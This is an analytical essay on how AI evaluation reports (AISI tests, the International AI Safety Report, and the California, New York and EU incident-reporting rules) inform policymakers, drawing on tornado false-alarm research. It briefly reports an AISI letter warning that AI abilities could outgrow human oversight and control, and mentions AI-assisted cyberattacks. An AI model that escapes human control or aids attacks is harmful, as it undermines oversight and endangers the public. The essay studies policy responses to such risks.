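The result surprised AISI, which had spent five months building Zero Energy and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. AISI's staff see test results more often than almost anyone, so regular exposure doesn't guarantee good forecasts. The forecasters who underestimated Mythos in the spring made a similar mistake. It would help if AISI published a forecast with each report and scored it in the next, so readers could see how often and in which direction the institute had been wrong.

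### A report for many governments at once

AISI publishes its own tests, whereas the *International AI Safety Report* summarizes research by others. Countries at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Bletchley, England, mandated the series. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated someone to its advisory panel, but the independent experts who wrote it had full control over its content. More than 100 experts contributed, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The UK government commissioned the report, and AISI houses its secretariat, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

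The first edition came out in January 2025. In October, the team published a shorter "Key Update" for policymakers. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, explains that they had decided a year was too long to wait. A second update followed six weeks later, and the next full edition came out ten weeks after that, on 3 February 2026.

Policymakers therefore got four documents in just over a year, but could seldom compare them. The first update was mostly about what AI could do, while the second covered safeguards and risk management (Bengio, Busch and colleagues, 2025, *International AI Safety Report 2025*). One figure that did show change over time was the number of AI companies with frameworks for managing risk, which more than doubled in 2025, although it remained unclear how well the frameworks worked (AAP, *Second Key Update of the International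 AI Safety Report released*).

A broad review also goes out of date quickly. The February edition noted that an AI agent had placed in the top 5% of teams in a major hacking competition. Nine weeks later, Anthropic announced Mythos. But many governments helped set up the report, so a minister who distrusts AI companies or Britain has less reason to dismiss it. The report is 220 pages long, though, so most ministers will know it only through a summary.

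Governments now have a similar series from the UN. Its scientific panel on AI released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, days before a meeting on AI governance in Geneva, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Bengio co-chairs that panel too, and both groups probably draw on much of the same research, so an official who reads both reports shouldn't count them as independent evidence.

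### Reports that the law requires

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI can't compel companies to share their models and depends on their goodwill. Voluntary reporting could therefore stop just when a company expects a bad result. Legislators in several places have made some reporting compulsory.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of advanced models. They must do this every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. They must also report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. From January 2027, the office must give the governor and legislature an annual report containing anonymized,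 combined information about those incidents.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It requires large developers to report a safety incident to the state within 72 hours, and a new state office will publish an annual report.

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them and to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The Commission gained the power to enforce these requirements a year later. Companies that sign a voluntary code of practice also send the AI Office a report on each of these models, and generally update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months.

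The information reported under these rules mostly reaches specialist officials. A California legislator will get a yearly account of incidents, from which she can learn little about what the newest models can do. A rise in incidents would be hard to interpret because it could mean that models have become more dangerous, that more people use them, or that companies have got better at noticing problems. The rules also fix the timing of reports more firmly than their contents, so a company that changes its tests every quarter could meet every deadline without giving the agency two comparable results.

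### Quoted by the prime minister

There is some evidence that politicians use regular reports, but hardly any on whether the reports change their beliefs. The UK government, for example, stated in 2025 that it uses AISI's findings in its daily dealings with AI companies, security agencies and other countries. No published study appears to have surveyed officials before and after a new edition of any of these reports, or even counted how many officials opened one.

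The most prominent use of AISI's work came on 30 November 2026, when the prime minister, Andy Burnham, read a parliamentary committee the conclusion of a letter from the institute's directors, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), the directors wrote that they believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI's abilities could outgrow people's ability to oversee and control it. Burnham read out that qualification too, although politicians often drop them.

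At the same meeting, the British prime minister announced a new government committee on AI, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*. So a public statement and an institutional change immediately followed a report with a named recipient. No one has shown that as much followed the trends report.

But the letter was only one of several influences on Burnham. The previous week, a cyberattack had forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline, and he said there was evidence that AI had assisted it. Two days before the meeting, he had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. He may have planned the committee before he read the letter and quoted it because it supported his plan. He also said that AI's salience had grown at an "unbelievable" speed since he took office in July, which suggests that many things had made the subject a higher priority for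 him.

A decision that Burnham had previously opposed would be better evidence that the letter changed his mind than a quotation would. But the case does illustrate one benefit of repeated reporting. Burnham was not yet prime minister when AISI published its trends report or its spring tests of Mythos, so only a later report could reach him in office.

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, responded more usefully to the Zero Energy result. According to Engadget, it advised organizations to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as outdated. An official who follows this advice will stop relying on an old score even if she never learns the new one.

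The NCSC's response is still weak evidence of changed beliefs. Its experts had helped review the network's security, so they knew the test better than most readers. The agency's deputy technology chief also warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organization.

### Tornado warnings and false alarms

More frequent reports could also lead officials to ignore them. Suppose each report has a 10% chance of raising an alarm that later looks mistaken. The chance of at least one such alarm in three years is 27% with one report a year and 72% with four.

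No one has measured this effect for AI evaluations, but researchers have studied it in weather warnings. Around three-quarters of US tornado warnings are false alarms. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009). They estimated that a similar tornado killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, probably because people who had sheltered for nothing were slower to shelter again. But false alarms weren't randomly assigned, so places with more of them may have differed in other ways.

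JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Liu and Michael Egnoto found no such effect in a later study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), which surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States. People's impressions of how often warnings were false didn't match the actual rate in their county, and neither the actual rate nor the number of warnings predicted whether they took protective action. However, the survey relied on people's own accounts, and some may say they take shelter when they don't. Simmons and Sutter counted deaths and injuries, which are harder to misreport, but they couldn't observe what people did when a warning came.

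*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) describes an experiment with a task closer to an official's job. Participants decided night after night whether to salt a town's roads, using a forecast and a recommendation that was sometimes a false alarm. Very high and very low rates of false alarms both led to worse decisions, while lowering the rate slightly made no significant difference. Adding the probability of freezing improved participants' decisions and made them more willing to follow the advice. This is a reason for evaluators to report how likely a harm is and how sure they are, instead of just announcing that a model is dangerous.

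After a tornado warning, everyone knows by the evening whether the tornado came, but it is often unclear whether a warning about AI was false. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* describes sceptics who pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos on several hacking tests and was released without causing a catastrophe. But AISI hadn't predicted a catastrophe, and its finding that a model could carry out an attack can be true even if nobody tries.

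The sceptics' argument could still lead an official to pay less attention over time, especially if she remembers the alarm better than the claim. The argument may also become less convincing later. Burnham told the committee in November that Britain had seen more AI-assisted cyberattacks that month than in the previous six months combined. An official who had dismissed the spring warnings as exaggerated might then reconsider, although it is often hard to establish whether attackers used AI.

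### Choosing the form of a regular report

The evidence is strongest for presenting results so that readers can compare them. US federal employees responded more to a programme's impact when they saw programmes side by side, and AISI's paired tests gave officials information that the April result alone couldn't. An institute that must replace a test could run at least one older model on the new test and print both results together. No experiment has tested this with AI evaluations.

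Reports should probably also include the reasoning behind each score and the score's limits, since education officials retained more of a finding after six weeks when they had read how researchers reached it. That might mean repeating the same short explanation in every edition, which would bore regular readers but help new ones.

Less evidence supports addressing reports to a named official. Burnham's use of the letter is a single case with several other possible explanations. In the field experiments, reaching officials in person or through colleagues worked better than emailing them, but the trials differed in too many ways to isolate the effect of addressing someone by name. An institute could test this cheaply by sending the same report to some offices as a general publication and to others as a letter asking a particular official to read it.

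A duty to respond is the least certain of these features. British ministers already reply in writing to reports from parliamentary committees, normally within two months, and a similar rule for AISI's reports would at least ensure that somebody read them. But Danish councillors who had to justify their answers became more biased, and a minister who had to defend her policy after every report might too. It might be safer to ask her department for a private forecast before each report and a short note afterwards on what it got wrong. Nobody has tested that either, and a department might not want to keep a record of its mistakes.
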